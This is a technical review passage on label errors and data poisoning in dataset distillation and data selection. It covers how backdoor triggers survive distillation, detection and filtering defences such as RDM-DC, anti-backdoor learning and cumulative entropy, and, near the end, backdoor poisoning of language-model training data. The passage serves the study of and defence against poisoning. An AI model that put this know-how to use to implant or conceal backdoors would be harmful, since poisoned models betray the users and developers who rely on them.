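The score separates the rare example from the mislabelled one, but it gives the rare example only about half the weight of a typical one. Maini and colleagues found that learning time counts against small subgroups, so a smaller $\lambda$ would protect rare examples better, though it might also catch fewer errors. The neighbour test could further reduce the weight of rare examples if the most similar images belong to other classes.

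TAD is riskier for rare examples. It sets its threshold at the class average, so some examples in nearly every class will fall below it, even if all the labels are right. These are likely to include rare examples, which often have a high loss. TAD then relabels them by their similarity to the most typical trusted images, which could turn a correct label into a wrong one.

### Tracing a synthetic image to its originals

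A developer who finds a wrong label in a coreset can look up the original example and correct or delete it, but a synthetic image has no single original. In distribution matching, each of the 5,000 images labelled "dog" contributes 0.02% of the average that the synthetic dog images are optimized to match. With 40% random errors, around 2,000 of those images are not dogs. Together they contribute 40% of the average, but removing any one of them would barely change it.

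Trajectory matching makes the link even less direct, because the original images affect the experts' weights, which then shape the synthetic images. Chen and colleagues identify a set of reliable originals but state that their method does not pair these with individual synthetic images. Influence functions estimate how much a training example affects a model, and Liu and Du describe work that used them to show that individual distilled images carry information specific to their class. This can help explain what a model learns from a synthetic image, but it doesn't identify the originals that produced it.

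Looking at the synthetic images may not reveal the wrong labels either. Cheng and colleagues show that when DATM distils each class into a single image, that image keeps recognisable features of its class even at high label error rates.

Someone who still has the original dataset can check and correct its labels, but to correct the distilled set they would have to train new experts and distil again. In Chen and colleagues' tests on one graphics card, a CIFAR-10 run with 50 images per class took 17 hours with DATM and 25 hours with their own method. Someone who receives only the distilled set can't repeat the distillation, and Cheng and colleagues see distillation as especially useful where privacy prevents people from sharing the original data.

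## What distillation does with poisoned samples

Distillation should, in principle, weaken a backdoor. A distilled version of CIFAR-10 may contain only 100 images, which leaves little room for features that most of the original images don't share. If only a few percent of the originals carry a trigger, the optimiser can reach a low loss without reproducing the trigger. Chung, Chou and colleagues (2023) write in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks on Dataset Distillation* that distillation can dilute a poorly designed trigger until the attack stops working.

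Averaging partly cancels random label errors, which pull the synthetic images in many directions, but it doesn't cancel a backdoor trigger, because every poisoned sample pairs the same pattern with the same label. How much of the pattern survives should therefore depend on the share of poisoned samples in the data the synthetic images have to match.

### The poisoning rate within the target class

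Gradient matching and distribution matching work on one class at a time, so the overall poisoning rate understates the rate they encounter in the target class. In the earlier example of class quotas, an attacker relabelled 2,500 poisoned images from nine classes as the tenth. The overall poisoning rate was only 5%, but a third of the target class's 7,500 images were poisoned, and the other classes contained no poisoned images.

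In distribution matching, the effect is easy to calculate. Let $\mu_t$ be the average features of the clean images in the target class and $\bar\mu$ the average over the other nine classes. If the trigger adds the same vector $\tau$ to the features of any image, the average that the synthetic images have to match is

$$m_t=\tfrac{2}{3}\,\mu_t+\tfrac{1}{3}\,(\bar\mu+\tau).$$

The birds, ships and frogs in the poisoned images average to $\bar\mu$, but the trigger remains at a third of its full strength. No other class average contains any of it, so $\tau/3$ is part of the difference between the target class and every other class. A linear classifier that learnt to recognise this weakened trigger would respond three times as strongly to the full one. If only 5% of the class were poisoned, $\tau/20$ would remain.

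If the class has 50 synthetic images, the optimiser could reach this average with the same matching loss by putting either a faint trigger in all 50 or a complete trigger in about 17.

Other methods don't concentrate the poison like this. The original formulation of distillation calculates the loss over the whole dataset, so the poisoned images make up 5% of it. The first measurements showed that backdoors survived the original method more easily than class-by-class matching, even though the lower concentration of poison should make them harder to preserve.

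### The first measurements

Liu, Li and colleagues published these measurements in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023). They used four datasets with ten classes each: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), STL10 (photographs much like those in CIFAR-10) and SVHN (digits from house numbers). They poisoned 1% of the training images with an ordinary patch (on CIFAR-10, about 9% of the images labelled as the target class). They then distilled each dataset with the original method and with gradient matching, and trained networks on the distilled data.

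The experiments used two networks, AlexNet and a small convolutional one, with 1, 10 and 50 synthetic images per class. The table gives the range of attack success rates across these settings. Without poisoning, the networks assigned 4–12% of triggered images to the target class.

| Dataset | Original method | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10–24% | 8–13% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 69–81% | 13–21% |
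| CIFAR-10, small network | 11–14% | 11–22% |
| STL10 | 11–15% | 9–17% |
| SVHN | 58–91% | 9–85% |

Distillation can dilute an ordinary trigger, but it does not do so reliably. The backdoor almost disappeared on Fashion-MNIST and STL10 but usually survived on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, the outcome of the original method depended on the network. Image simplicity doesn't explain the pattern, since Fashion-MNIST is at least as simple as SVHN.

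Larger distilled sets gave less protection on SVHN. With gradient matching, increasing the set from ten to 50 images per class raised attack success from 33% to 76% on one network and from 43% to 85% on the other. As with wrong labels, this is probably because a larger set has room for less typical content as well.

Liu and colleagues suggest that compression removes the trigger, and that the optimiser may treat part of the backdoor as noise. Their results don't explain why the original method preserved the backdoor more often. Possibly this is because its loss includes the poisoned originals, so the loss falls when a network trained on the synthetic images learns the backdoor. Gradient matching doesn't test for this directly. It also preserved less of the ordinary content. With AlexNet and ten images per class on CIFAR-10, it gave about 36% accuracy, compared with 65% for the original method.

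A trigger can fail to survive distillation even when a large share of the target class is poisoned. Liu and colleagues raised the overall poisoning rate on STL10, using AlexNet and the original method. Attack success stayed below 18% at rates up to 5%, although at 5% about a third of the images labelled as the target class would have been poisoned. It reached 99% only when half the dataset was poisoned.

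The CIFAR-100 results are even harder to reconcile with the class-average calculation. Each class has only 500 training images, so poisoning 1% of the dataset would double the size of the target class and make half of it poisoned. Yet after gradient matching, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time, no more often than on a clean model. Models trained on the distilled sets reached only about 20% accuracy on ordinary images, so the sets may have had little capacity to encode a trigger.

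Triggers designed for distillation survived it far more reliably, and in most of these tests they worked almost every time once there were at least ten synthetic images per class.

### Three ways to lose a backdoor

Chung and colleagues worked out when a backdoor should persist. They analysed kernel inducing points (KIP), a method with the same aim as the original formulation but with a simpler model in place of the neural network. A kernel $k(x,x')$ is a function that measures how similar two images are. The model's prediction for an image is a weighted sum of its similarities to the synthetic images, and the best weights have an exact formula:

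$$f_S(x)=k(x,X_S)\,\big[k(X_S,X_S)+N_S\lambda I\big]^{-1}\,Y_S .$$

Here $X_S$ and $Y_S$ are the synthetic images and their labels, $N_S$ is the number of synthetic images, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ controls how closely the model has to fit the synthetic data. With this formula, we can compute what a model learns from a synthetic set without simulating a training run.

The analysis divides the model's expected loss on new triggered images into three parts. Leaving out a constant factor,

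$$\text{loss on triggered images}\ \le\ \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\big(L_{\text{conflict}}+L_{\text{projection}}\big)+\text{generalisation gap},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate. If all three parts are small enough, the backdoor survives.

**Conflict loss** measures how badly the clean and poisoned data contradict each other. It is the error that remains when the model trains on the full poisoned dataset, before any distillation:

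$$L_{\text{conflict}}=\frac{1}{N}\,\big\lVert Y-K(K+N\lambda I)^{-1}Y\big\rVert^2 .$$

$K$ contains the similarities between all $N$ original images, and $Y$ contains their labels. If cats have the label 1 and dogs 0 in the clean data, and the labels are swapped in the poisoned data, no model can fit both. For two identical pictures labelled 0 and 1, the best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on each.

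A trigger largely avoids this conflict because it makes the poisoned images different from the clean ones. The model can label a bird with the patch "aeroplane" and still label other birds "bird". But if the patch barely changes the kernel's similarity scores, the model has to give different labels to images it can hardly tell apart, and the conflict loss rises.

**Projection loss** is what the compression itself costs. A model trained on 50,000 images can combine 50,000 similarity functions, one for each image, whereas a model trained on 100 synthetic images has only 100. The projection loss is the smallest average squared difference between the predictions of the two models:

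$$L_{\text{projection}}=\min_S\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\big\lVert f_S(x_i)-f_{\text{full}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2 .$$

Chung and colleagues compare distillation to summarising a 10,000-word article in 100 words. The more complicated the article, the more the summary loses. A backdoor with one trigger and one target class is a simple rule, so a few synthetic images may be enough to express it.

Random label errors do badly on both counts, because they conflict with nearby correctly labelled images and the model has to memorise each one separately.

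**The generalisation gap** is the difference between the loss on the triggered images in the training set and the loss on new ones. A standard theorem limits it to

$$2\hat{R}+3L\,\Gamma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N_B}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. $\hat{R}$ measures how flexible the model is, $L$ limits how quickly the loss can change from one example to another, $N_B$ is the number of poisoned images, and $\Gamma$ is the greatest distance between any two triggered examples. The more of the picture a trigger covers, the more alike the triggered images are and the smaller $\Gamma$ becomes. In the extreme case, where the trigger replaces the whole picture, all triggered images are identical and $\Gamma$ is zero.

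The number of poisoned images therefore matters as well as the rate. With a fifth as many poisoned images, the second term is about 2.2 times as large. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues distilled only a fifth of the original images, both ordinary and specially designed triggers generally worked less well. But a smaller dataset also contains less ordinary information, so their test doesn't isolate the effect of the poison count.

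### What the bound says about dilution

The factor $1/\varepsilon$ expresses the dilution argument mathematically. If 5% of the images are poisoned, the factor is 20. A combined conflict and projection loss of 0.01 would be negligible for the whole dataset but would allow a loss of 0.2 on the poisoned images. For the clean images, the factor is only 1.05. A model trained on the distilled set can thus fit nearly all the clean images and fail to fit many of the poisoned ones, with little effect on its average loss.

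However, the formula gives only an upper limit on the loss. A low limit means that the backdoor must survive distillation, but the backdoor may also survive when the limit is high, because the true loss may be far lower. The analysis can therefore explain why some backdoors persist, but it can't certify that a distilled set is safe.

In Chung and colleagues' experiments with KIP, even small, plain patches mostly survived. The smallest patch succeeded 66% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 100 synthetic images and 82% with 500. On GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, it succeeded 74% of the time with 430 synthetic images and 77% with 2,150. Success rose with patch size, up to 100% for a patch that covered the entire image. Accuracy on ordinary images was at most about 2 points lower than without poisoning. The experiments did not show the trade-off between trigger size and accuracy that Liu and colleagues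 had reported.

These results are for the kernel model the images were optimised for. When Chung and colleagues trained a ResNet on the 100 distilled CIFAR-10 images instead, the smallest patch succeeded only 14% of the time, not much above the 10% expected by chance. Only the largest patches still worked reliably. Accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from about 42% to 23%. Changing the network weakened the backdoor mainly because it made the distilled set less useful overall.

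The results for plain triggers don't carry over well to other distillation methods either. In *SNEAKDOOR*, Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested the simpler trigger from the kernel study with four methods based on matching gradients, features or attention maps. It succeeded between 14% and 67% of the time on CIFAR-10, but less than 20% of the time in nearly all the tests on four other datasets. They also showed that poison can survive distillation while being much harder to notice in both the synthetic images and the triggered inputs.

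For a backdoor to survive distillation, the poisoned images must be distinguishable from clean ones, the backdoor must be simple enough to fit into a few synthetic images, and new triggered inputs must resemble those in the training data. These conditions are hard to check because how well a trigger meets them depends on the dataset, the size of the distilled set, the distillation method and the network.

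### How targeted poison shifts the average

Like backdoors, targeted poisons can survive distillation. Zheng and Li, in *RDM-DC*, studied targeted poisoning of distribution matching. At a poisoning rate of 1%, attacks meant to lower overall accuracy had no noticeable effect, but targeted attacks often worked.

They explain the difference with a quantity they call the poisoned deviation, which is the part of an average that comes from the poisoned data. If $\mu_D$ and $\mu_B$ are the average features of the clean and poisoned images in a class, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate within it, the class average becomes

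$$\mu_P=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mu_D+\varepsilon\,\mu_B .$$

The poisoned deviation is the term $\varepsilon\mu_B$. A vector of $d$ features, each of roughly constant size, has a length proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, so the deviation is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. The class average is of order $\sqrt{d}$, so the deviation relative to it is of order $\varepsilon$. A deviation of a few per cent hardly affects most predictions, but it can change the prediction for one image if all the poisoned samples push in that image's direction.

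Zheng and Li's defence, RDM-DC, corrects the average before the synthetic images have to match it. For each batch of original images from a class, it does the following:

1. Calculate the average of the features and their covariance, which describes how much they vary in each direction.
2. Find the direction in which they vary most.
3. Score each image by its distance from the average along that direction alone.
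4. Discard the images with the highest scores, up to three times the expected poisoning rate.
5. Recalculate the average from the remaining images and match the synthetic images to it.

Distance along a single direction separates poisoned images from clean ones better than total distance does. Suppose the features have 2,000 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each, 10% of the images are poisoned, and the poisoned group lies 7 units from the clean one. Because ordinary variation adds up over 2,000 dimensions, a typical clean image is about 44.7 units from the class average and a typical poisoned one about 45.2. A filter based on total distance could hardly separate them. Along the line between the two groups, however, the poisoned images are about 6.3 units from the average and the clean ones only 0.7, give or take 1. The variance along that line is 5.4, compared with 1 in every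 other direction, so step 2 should find that line.

### From order ε to order ε squared

Zheng and Li prove that this kind of filter reduces the poisoned deviation from order $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ to order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. Leaving out constants, that makes it ten times smaller when 10% of a class is poisoned and a hundred times smaller when 1% is. The proof requires that neither group's features have a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, and that the groups are far enough apart:

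$$\lVert\mu_D-\mu_B\rVert^2\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},\qquad \alpha>\frac{2665}{576}\approx 4.6 .$$

At a 10% rate, the distance between the groups must be at least about $6.8\,\sigma$. The distance of 7 in the example just meets this condition.

If the groups are closer together than that, the filter may miss the poison, but Zheng and Li argue that the attack should then fail anyway because the poison can't move the average by more than $\sqrt{\alpha\varepsilon}\,\sigma$, which is about $0.7\,\sigma$ at a 10% rate. Attacks that changed the images only slightly did not succeed in their experiments, which supports this argument, but Zheng and Li do not prove that a shift of this size is harmless.

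The theorem suggests discarding about $2\varepsilon$ of the images, half of them poisoned and half clean. RDM-DC discards $3\varepsilon$ to leave some margin, so the user needs to estimate $\varepsilon$, the poisoning rate. When all the poison is in one class, this has to be the rate within that class. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the poisoned images all came from the attacker's target class, so an overall rate of 1% meant 10% of that class. By this rule, the filter should discard 30% of each batch.

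Zheng and Li compared RDM-DC with three simpler ways of making an average robust. They used 50 synthetic images per class, five different target images and five distillation runs for each. These are the results against an attack that they designed for distribution matching:

| Average used for matching | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 59.3% | 60% |
| Median of each feature | 44.1% | 60% |
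| Average without the extreme values of each feature | 51.1% | 60% |
| Average without the images farthest from the centre | 57.0% | 44% |
| RDM-DC | 57.7% | 0% |

The two methods that treat each feature separately lost a lot of accuracy and did not stop the attack. Discarding the most distant images helped a little, as the example with 2,000 dimensions suggests. RDM-DC stopped the attack in all 25 runs and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

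The defence also stopped every attack in the other tests. Without it, an attack originally designed for ordinary training had worked in 20% of runs. On Tiny-ImageNet, the defence reduced attack success from 100% to 0% and accuracy from 18.5% to 17.7%. In the most severe test, where the poisoned samples were the target image with the attacker's label, it again reduced attack success from 100% to 0%.

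Five target images are too few to rule out occasional failures on CIFAR-10, and none of these attacks was designed to get past the filter. The synthetic images in these experiments started as random noise, whereas many distillation methods start from original images to save time. Zheng and Li warn that if some of those originals are poisoned, every method they tested becomes very vulnerable. The filter can't help in that case, because it corrects only the average and the poison is already in the synthetic set.

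RDM-DC would also struggle with the backdoor example at the start of this section. A third of the target class is poisoned there, so discarding three times the poisoning rate means discarding the entire class. Using the overall rate of 5% instead would discard 15% of the class, or 1,125 images. Even if all of those were poisoned, 1,375 of the remaining 6,375 images (22%) would be too. The fallback argument is also weaker, because at a rate of one third, groups that are too close together for the theorem can still shift the average by up to $1.2\,\sigma$.

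The filter might still remove some of this poison with a threshold in between, because triggered images from other classes should stand out from the clean images of the target class. Zheng and Li did not test the filter on backdoors or measure its effect on rare subgroups, which, like poisoned images, could lie far from the average.

They expect the same approach to work for gradient matching if the filter uses gradients instead of features. This seems plausible for backdoors, since *BackdoorBench* found that the gradients of poisoned samples agree strongly, but the gradient filter would need its own tests.

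### When the distilled set itself comes from an attacker

A filter like RDM-DC protects only against people who contribute poisoned data. Zheng and Li consider a trusted organisation, such as a hospital or government agency, that collects data from many people, distils it and shares the result. Liu and colleagues consider an attacker who runs the distillation service. The customer may have supplied clean data or bought the distilled set to avoid handling the originals. In either case, the attacker can leave out any filter and check that the backdoor works before delivering the set. Liu and Du describe a similar attack on condensed graphs that also had a high success rate.

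Customers can't count on spotting a trigger by eye, even though 100 images are quick to look through. Liu and colleagues report that an ordinary trigger was hard to make out in the distilled images. Synthetic images often look strange anyway, so it's harder to tell what is suspicious.

An attacker could also wait until a clean distilled set is published and then change it. Ordinary poisoning is not very effective at this stage. When Liu and colleagues poisoned one of the 100 images in a finished CIFAR-10 set, the attack succeeded only 15% of the time. But *Poisoned Distillation* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed that more sophisticated changes to a released set can install a backdoor without access to the original data, although people had considered such sets resistant.

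A cryptographic signature from the publisher would reveal changes made after release, but not poison already in the set when the publisher signed it. The recipient also has very little data for a statistical test, with no originals and perhaps ten synthetic images per class.

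## Selection scores as poisoning detectors

Someone who still has the original training set is better placed to detect poisoning, because most selection rules give every original example a score. If backdoored samples tend to have low loss or low entropy, the bottom of the ranking could serve as a list of suspects, though how good that list is depends on its purpose.

Ranking means ordering samples by how suspicious they look, so that a person checking images by hand reaches the poisoned ones early. Exclusion means choosing a training subset with little or no poison. Identification means working out which samples are poisoned, for instance to delete them, study the trigger or find out who supplied them.

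The AUROC, which Horváth and colleagues used for wrong labels, suits ranking. For exclusion, the important number is how many poisoned samples stay in the subset. Identification needs two measures:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{poisoned samples flagged}}{\text{all samples flagged}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{poisoned samples flagged}}{\text{all poisoned samples}}.$$

Neither precision nor recall is enough on its own to judge a detector. A detector that flags the whole dataset has 100% recall, and one that flags only one image has 100% precision if that image is poisoned.

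### Excluding poison without identifying it

The cumulative-entropy defence by Zhao and Wressnegger is very good at exclusion. Suppose we treat every image it discards from CIFAR-10 as flagged. Their published coreset sizes and poisoning rates then give these results:

| Attack | Images discarded | Poisoned images among them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 23,075 | 2,500 | 100% | 10.8% |
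| WaNet | 21,085 | about 2,440 | 98% | 11.6% |
| Adaptive Blend | 21,985 | about 2,350 | 94% | 10.7% |

Flagging images at random would give a precision of 5%, so a discarded image is only about twice as likely to be poisoned as one picked at random from the full dataset. Roughly nine in ten of the discarded images are clean.

Coreset sizes in the table are relative to the whole dataset. Under Zhao and Wressnegger's other definition, which counts only the clean images, the Blend coreset would have about 25,600 images and a precision of 10.2%.

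A score can rank poisoned images well even when the discarded set has low precision. Discarding 23,075 images, of which only 2,500 can be poisoned, gives a precision of at most 10.8%. If the poisoned images had the lowest entropies of all, the AUROC would be 1, and flagging the lowest 2,500 would identify them perfectly. If all 20,575 discarded clean images had lower entropies than the poisoned ones, the AUROC would be only 0.57. Both rankings produce the same coreset, so we can infer little about how well entropy identifies poisoned images from how well the coreset excludes them.

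Zhao and Wressnegger split the data imprecisely on purpose, arguing in their conference slides that "a non-precise splitting is more robust". A defence that tries to keep every clean image has to decide about the easy ones that closely resemble poison, whereas a coreset can leave them out. But because their defence sets its cutoff at the average entropy, it discards many images whether or not any are poisoned, so a large number of discards is not evidence of an attack.

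### Flagging only one per cent

Anti-backdoor learning flags very few images and aims to be right about them. It relies on backdoored images having a low loss early in training, but it also changes the training to make the difference larger. In the original set-up, a run of 100 epochs went as follows:

1. For 20 epochs, train on the whole dataset, but whenever an example's loss falls below 0.5, reverse the update so that the loss rises again.
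2. Flag the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
3. Train normally on the whole dataset for 60 epochs to recover accuracy.
4. For the last 20 epochs, train the network at a low learning rate to do worse on the flagged examples.

The first step replaces the usual loss $\ell$ with $\text{sign}(\ell-0.5)\,\ell$. When an example's loss falls below 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the given label, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. The loss on clean examples should therefore stay near 0.5, while the loss on backdoored examples falls too fast for the sign change to keep it there.

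*Anti-Backdoor Learning* measured the precision of the flagged 1% under the BadNets patch attack, with 10% of the data poisoned. Without the loss floor, precision was 26% on CIFAR-10, 89% on GTSRB and 21% on a subset of ImageNet. With the floor, it was 100% on all three. About 130 of the 500 CIFAR-10 images flagged by raw loss were poisoned, compared with the 50 expected from random flagging.

Even with perfect precision, recall was only 10%, because the 500 flagged images were a tenth of the 5,000 poisoned ones. Attack success was still 100% after the defender discarded the flagged images and trained a new network. Discarding 20% of the dataset instead reduced attack success to 11.2% after retraining, but precision fell to 50% or less, because at most 5,000 of the 10,000 flagged images could have been poisoned.

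Unlearning, the fourth step above, needs far fewer flagged images and reduced attack success to 3.0% with the original 500. The poisoned images all link the same trigger to the target class, so a few hundred correctly flagged ones can be enough to weaken that link. With half the dataset poisoned, the method still reduced BadNets' success rate to 5.0%, although three other attacks succeeded 16–27% of the time.

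Later tests were less favourable. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, Zhao and Wressnegger found that attacks on networks trained this way succeeded 25.6% of the time on average, and about 60% of the time for WaNet and Adaptive Blend. On GTSRB, five of eight attacks succeeded more than half the time. One of them, BadNets, succeeded 53.1% of the time, although the original paper reported 0.03% on the same dataset. Its success rate had a standard deviation of 50 points across five runs, so the defence probably worked almost completely in some runs and failed almost completely in others.

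The two studies used different networks and poisoning rates. Zhao and Wressnegger also kept the loss floor at 0.5 throughout, although they noted that the best value depends on the attack. The failures most likely occurred because the flagged 1% contained too few poisoned images, in which case the network unlearns useful examples and keeps the backdoor.

### What a false alarm costs

On an unpoisoned dataset, every flag is false. Zhao and Wressnegger measured how much accuracy six defences lose in this case:

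| Defence | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 98.4% | 62.2% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 83.4% | 91.8% | 37.5% |
| DBD | 92.3% | 93.4% | 51.8% |
| CBD | 92.9% | 80.5% | 51.0% |
| V&B | 94.2% | 92.5% | 58.9% |
| Harvey | 93.8% | 98.0% | 60.9% |
| Cumulative entropy | 94.8% | 98.1% | 61.2% |

DBD learns image features without labels before it splits the data. CBD trains a backdoored network, then trains a second network to share as little as possible with the first. V&B and Harvey use a backdoored network to find suspicious samples. Harvey, the method in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, keeps retraining that network on those samples to separate them more accurately from the rest.

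The harm from a false flag depends on what the defence does with the flagged image. Discarding 500 of 50,000 images hardly matters, which is why cumulative entropy can tolerate such low precision. Unlearning 500 correctly labelled images is worse, because it trains the network to misclassify them and probably others like them. This would explain why anti-backdoor learning was less accurate when trained on clean CIFAR-10 (83.4%) than on poisoned versions of it (88.6% on average), where at least some of the flagged images were poisoned.

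*Anti-Backdoor Learning* reported much smaller drops in accuracy on clean data, between 0.7 and 1.6 points on its three datasets, although its CIFAR-10 network started from a lower accuracy, 89.1%. The later comparison may also be biased, because Zhao and Wressnegger designed the two defences that lost the least accuracy overall and ran the others with their default settings. An independent comparison would be useful, but a 25-point drop on Tiny-ImageNet is too large to dismiss.

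### Detectors that widen the gap

Methods designed to identify poisoned examples usually alter training to make those examples easier to separate from clean ones, as anti-backdoor learning does, rather than relying only on an existing score.

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) calls its method confusion training. The defender takes a small number of images known to be clean, gives them random labels and mixes batches of them into training on the suspect dataset. The random labels prevent the network from learning the ordinary link between content and class, but leave the link between trigger and target class intact because none of these clean images contains the trigger. The trained network therefore fails to predict the labels of clean images but still predicts those of backdoored ones.

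*基于反向遗忘的后门毒化样本检测* (闫 and 尤, 2026) detects poisoned samples by "reverse forgetting", a method closer to cumulative entropy. It makes a backdoored network quickly forget the clean majority while continuing to learn from suspicious samples, then uses the entropy of each prediction to decide which samples are poisoned. Averaged over four well-known attacks, it flagged 99.28% of the poisoned samples and 0.06% of the clean ones.

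Even such a low false-alarm rate can mean poor precision if poison is rare:

| Poisoned images out of 50,000 | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2,482 | 29 | 99% |
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 62% |
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 0% |

The calculation assumes that the detector works equally well at every poisoning rate. It may do worse with only 50 poisoned images, since a network learns a rare trigger more slowly. Still, a person could check 80 flagged images in a few minutes, but not the 23,000 images that the Blend coreset left out.

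### Label errors and backdoors in the same dataset

Real datasets contain wrong labels even when nobody has attacked them. In the earlier idealised example, all 2,500 backdoored samples had a low loss and all 5,000 mislabelled samples had a high one. If we treat low loss as suspicious, the AUROC for detecting backdoors is 1. For detecting bad samples of either kind it is only a third, which is worse than guessing, because two-thirds of the bad samples are mislabelled and rank as the least suspicious.

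Flagging both the highest and lowest scores would catch everything here. In a real dataset, it would also flag many clean images and have the same drawbacks as the two-sided selection rule.

Comparing whole learning curves could reveal both examples whose loss falls unusually fast and examples whose loss stays unusually high. The method in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) records every example's loss after each epoch, compares that curve with those of a few images known to be clean, and rejects a fixed fraction of the dataset as anomalous. Correct but rare examples could also stand out, and rejecting a fixed fraction guarantees false positives on a clean dataset.

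A second score can separate groups that the first one mixes together. Shen et al. (2025), in *Bi-Perspective Splitting Defense*, combine loss statistics with a test based on what the images show, and don't need a clean reference set. In principle, the two kinds of evidence should combine like this:

| Sample | Loss once the network has learnt the trigger | Does the label fit the picture? |
|---|---|---|
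| Typical, correct label | low | yes |
| Random label error | high until memorised | no |
| Backdoor with a changed label | low | no |
| Clean-label backdoor | low | yes |
| Rare, correct label | often high | hard to tell |

When an image doesn't match its label, a low loss suggests a backdoor and a high loss suggests an ordinary labelling error. Clean-label backdoor images look typical in both their loss and their match to the label. For these, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* recommends examining the network's internal features or making training more robust.

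Shen et al. report that their defence beats earlier ones by over 20% on the average "defense effectiveness rating". As Zhao and Wressnegger define it, this rating is

$$\text{DER}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\max(0,\Delta\text{ASR})-\max(0,\Delta\text{ACC})+1\big],$$

where $\Delta\text{ASR}$ and $\Delta\text{ACC}$ are the drops in attack success and ordinary accuracy. A defence that changes nothing gets 50%. The rating describes the trained model, so a high value doesn't show that the method identified the right samples, or that it would tell them apart from label errors.

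No published experiment seems to have counted how many accidental label errors and how many backdoored samples a score finds when both are in the same dataset. The nearest evidence comes from Zhao and Wressnegger, who gave random labels to some of the images carrying a trigger. With their defence in place, BadNets succeeded 1.0% of the time when all the poisoned images had the target label, 6.6% when 30% had random labels and 16.6% when half did. So wrong labels can interfere with removing a backdoor, but accidental errors on images without triggers may have a different effect.

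The distinction between poisoned and mislabelled data can also disappear. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) concerns label auditing under backdoors that an attacker installs by changing only labels. These poisoned samples are ordinary pictures with wrong labels, and they differ from accidental errors only in the pattern of the mislabelling.

### Distillation as a detector

Researchers do not appear to have used distillation to detect poisoned examples in the original training data. Work on backdoors and distillation is mostly about attacks. *Dark Distillation* (2025) describes one such attack and leaves defences to future work.

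Distilled images are hard to use for detection, which requires a verdict on each original image, because, as Chung and colleagues note, a distilled image has no clear connection to particular originals. Someone who finds a trigger in a synthetic image learns that the dataset is poisoned and perhaps what the trigger looks like. They could then search the originals for that pattern, but the search, rather than distillation, would identify the poisoned images.

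Zheng and Li's filter does score individual original images, but it runs before the matching step and doesn't use the synthetic images. It is also designed to exclude images, and it discards up to three times the expected number of poisoned ones. If that expected number is right, the filter's precision can't be much above a third.

### Sentences instead of images

Most of this evidence comes from small photographs, and tests on text are fewer. For the text test mentioned earlier, Zhao and Wressnegger fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to classify film reviews. They compared their results with published ones for SEEP, a defence designed for text:

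| Trigger | SEEP: accuracy | SEEP: attack success | Cumulative entropy: accuracy | Cumulative entropy: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare word | 92.6% | 7.4% | 92.3% | 4.9% |
| A sentence structure | 91.5% | 10.0% | 91.7% | 12.7% |

The attack success rates are higher than those for images, but this task has only two classes. Even a clean model with 92% accuracy would classify about 8% of negative reviews as positive, if its errors were evenly balanced. The rare-word backdoor was therefore probably gone, and the other backdoor was at most slightly active.

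BERT still assigns each text to one of a few classes, so its predictions have an entropy much like an image classifier's. A chatbot writes long answers instead of choosing a single label. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) filters backdoored samples out of fine-tuning data for large language models using the spectral entropy of each sample's gradient, which measures how evenly the gradient's strength is distributed over different directions. Poisoned samples had higher spectral entropy than clean ones. This doesn't contradict the low entropy found for poisoned samples in the image results, because that was the entropy of the network's predictions. But a rule such as "discard low entropy" can't be applied unchanged in both settings.

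### Data selection for language models

Developers already select data for language models, usually by quality. For instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, they often keep only a small part of a large pool. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) points out that poisoned samples must pass this selection to affect the model, yet earlier attack studies mostly put them straight into the training set. The success rates in those studies may therefore overstate the danger from crude poison. But poisoned samples don't have to look harmful or badly written, so filters for quality and harmful content can let them through.

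*Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (2026) adds that researchers have evaluated such selectors with honest suppliers, and that a selector that is better at finding useful data isn't automatically safer. Its defence, CONCERT, combines the rankings of two dissimilar selectors and tests whether any supplier is over-represented among the selected records. Suppose a supplier provides 1,000 of 50,000 records and 5,000 are selected. If selection were unrelated to the supplier, about 100 of that supplier's records would be selected, give or take 9. If 150 are, chance is a very unlikely explanation. With many suppliers, some will exceed their share by luck, so the method corrects for the number of tests.

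This identifies suppliers instead of samples. A supplier of unusually good data would also be over-represented, so a positive result is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove an attack.

### How many poisoned documents are too many

For language models, the number of poisoned documents that a filter misses seems to matter more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size they tested. They also continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters at poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%, and attack success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on. The amount of clean data also made little difference when they fine-tuned a chatbot to obey harmful requests containing a trigger.

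If this holds generally, whether a filter that catches 90% of the poison is good enough depends on how many poisoned documents the dataset contains. Such a filter would reduce 1,000 to 100, which were too few to implant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' pretraining tests, but it would reduce 2,500 to 250, which were enough. Further training on clean text did slowly weaken a backdoor that the model had already learnt.

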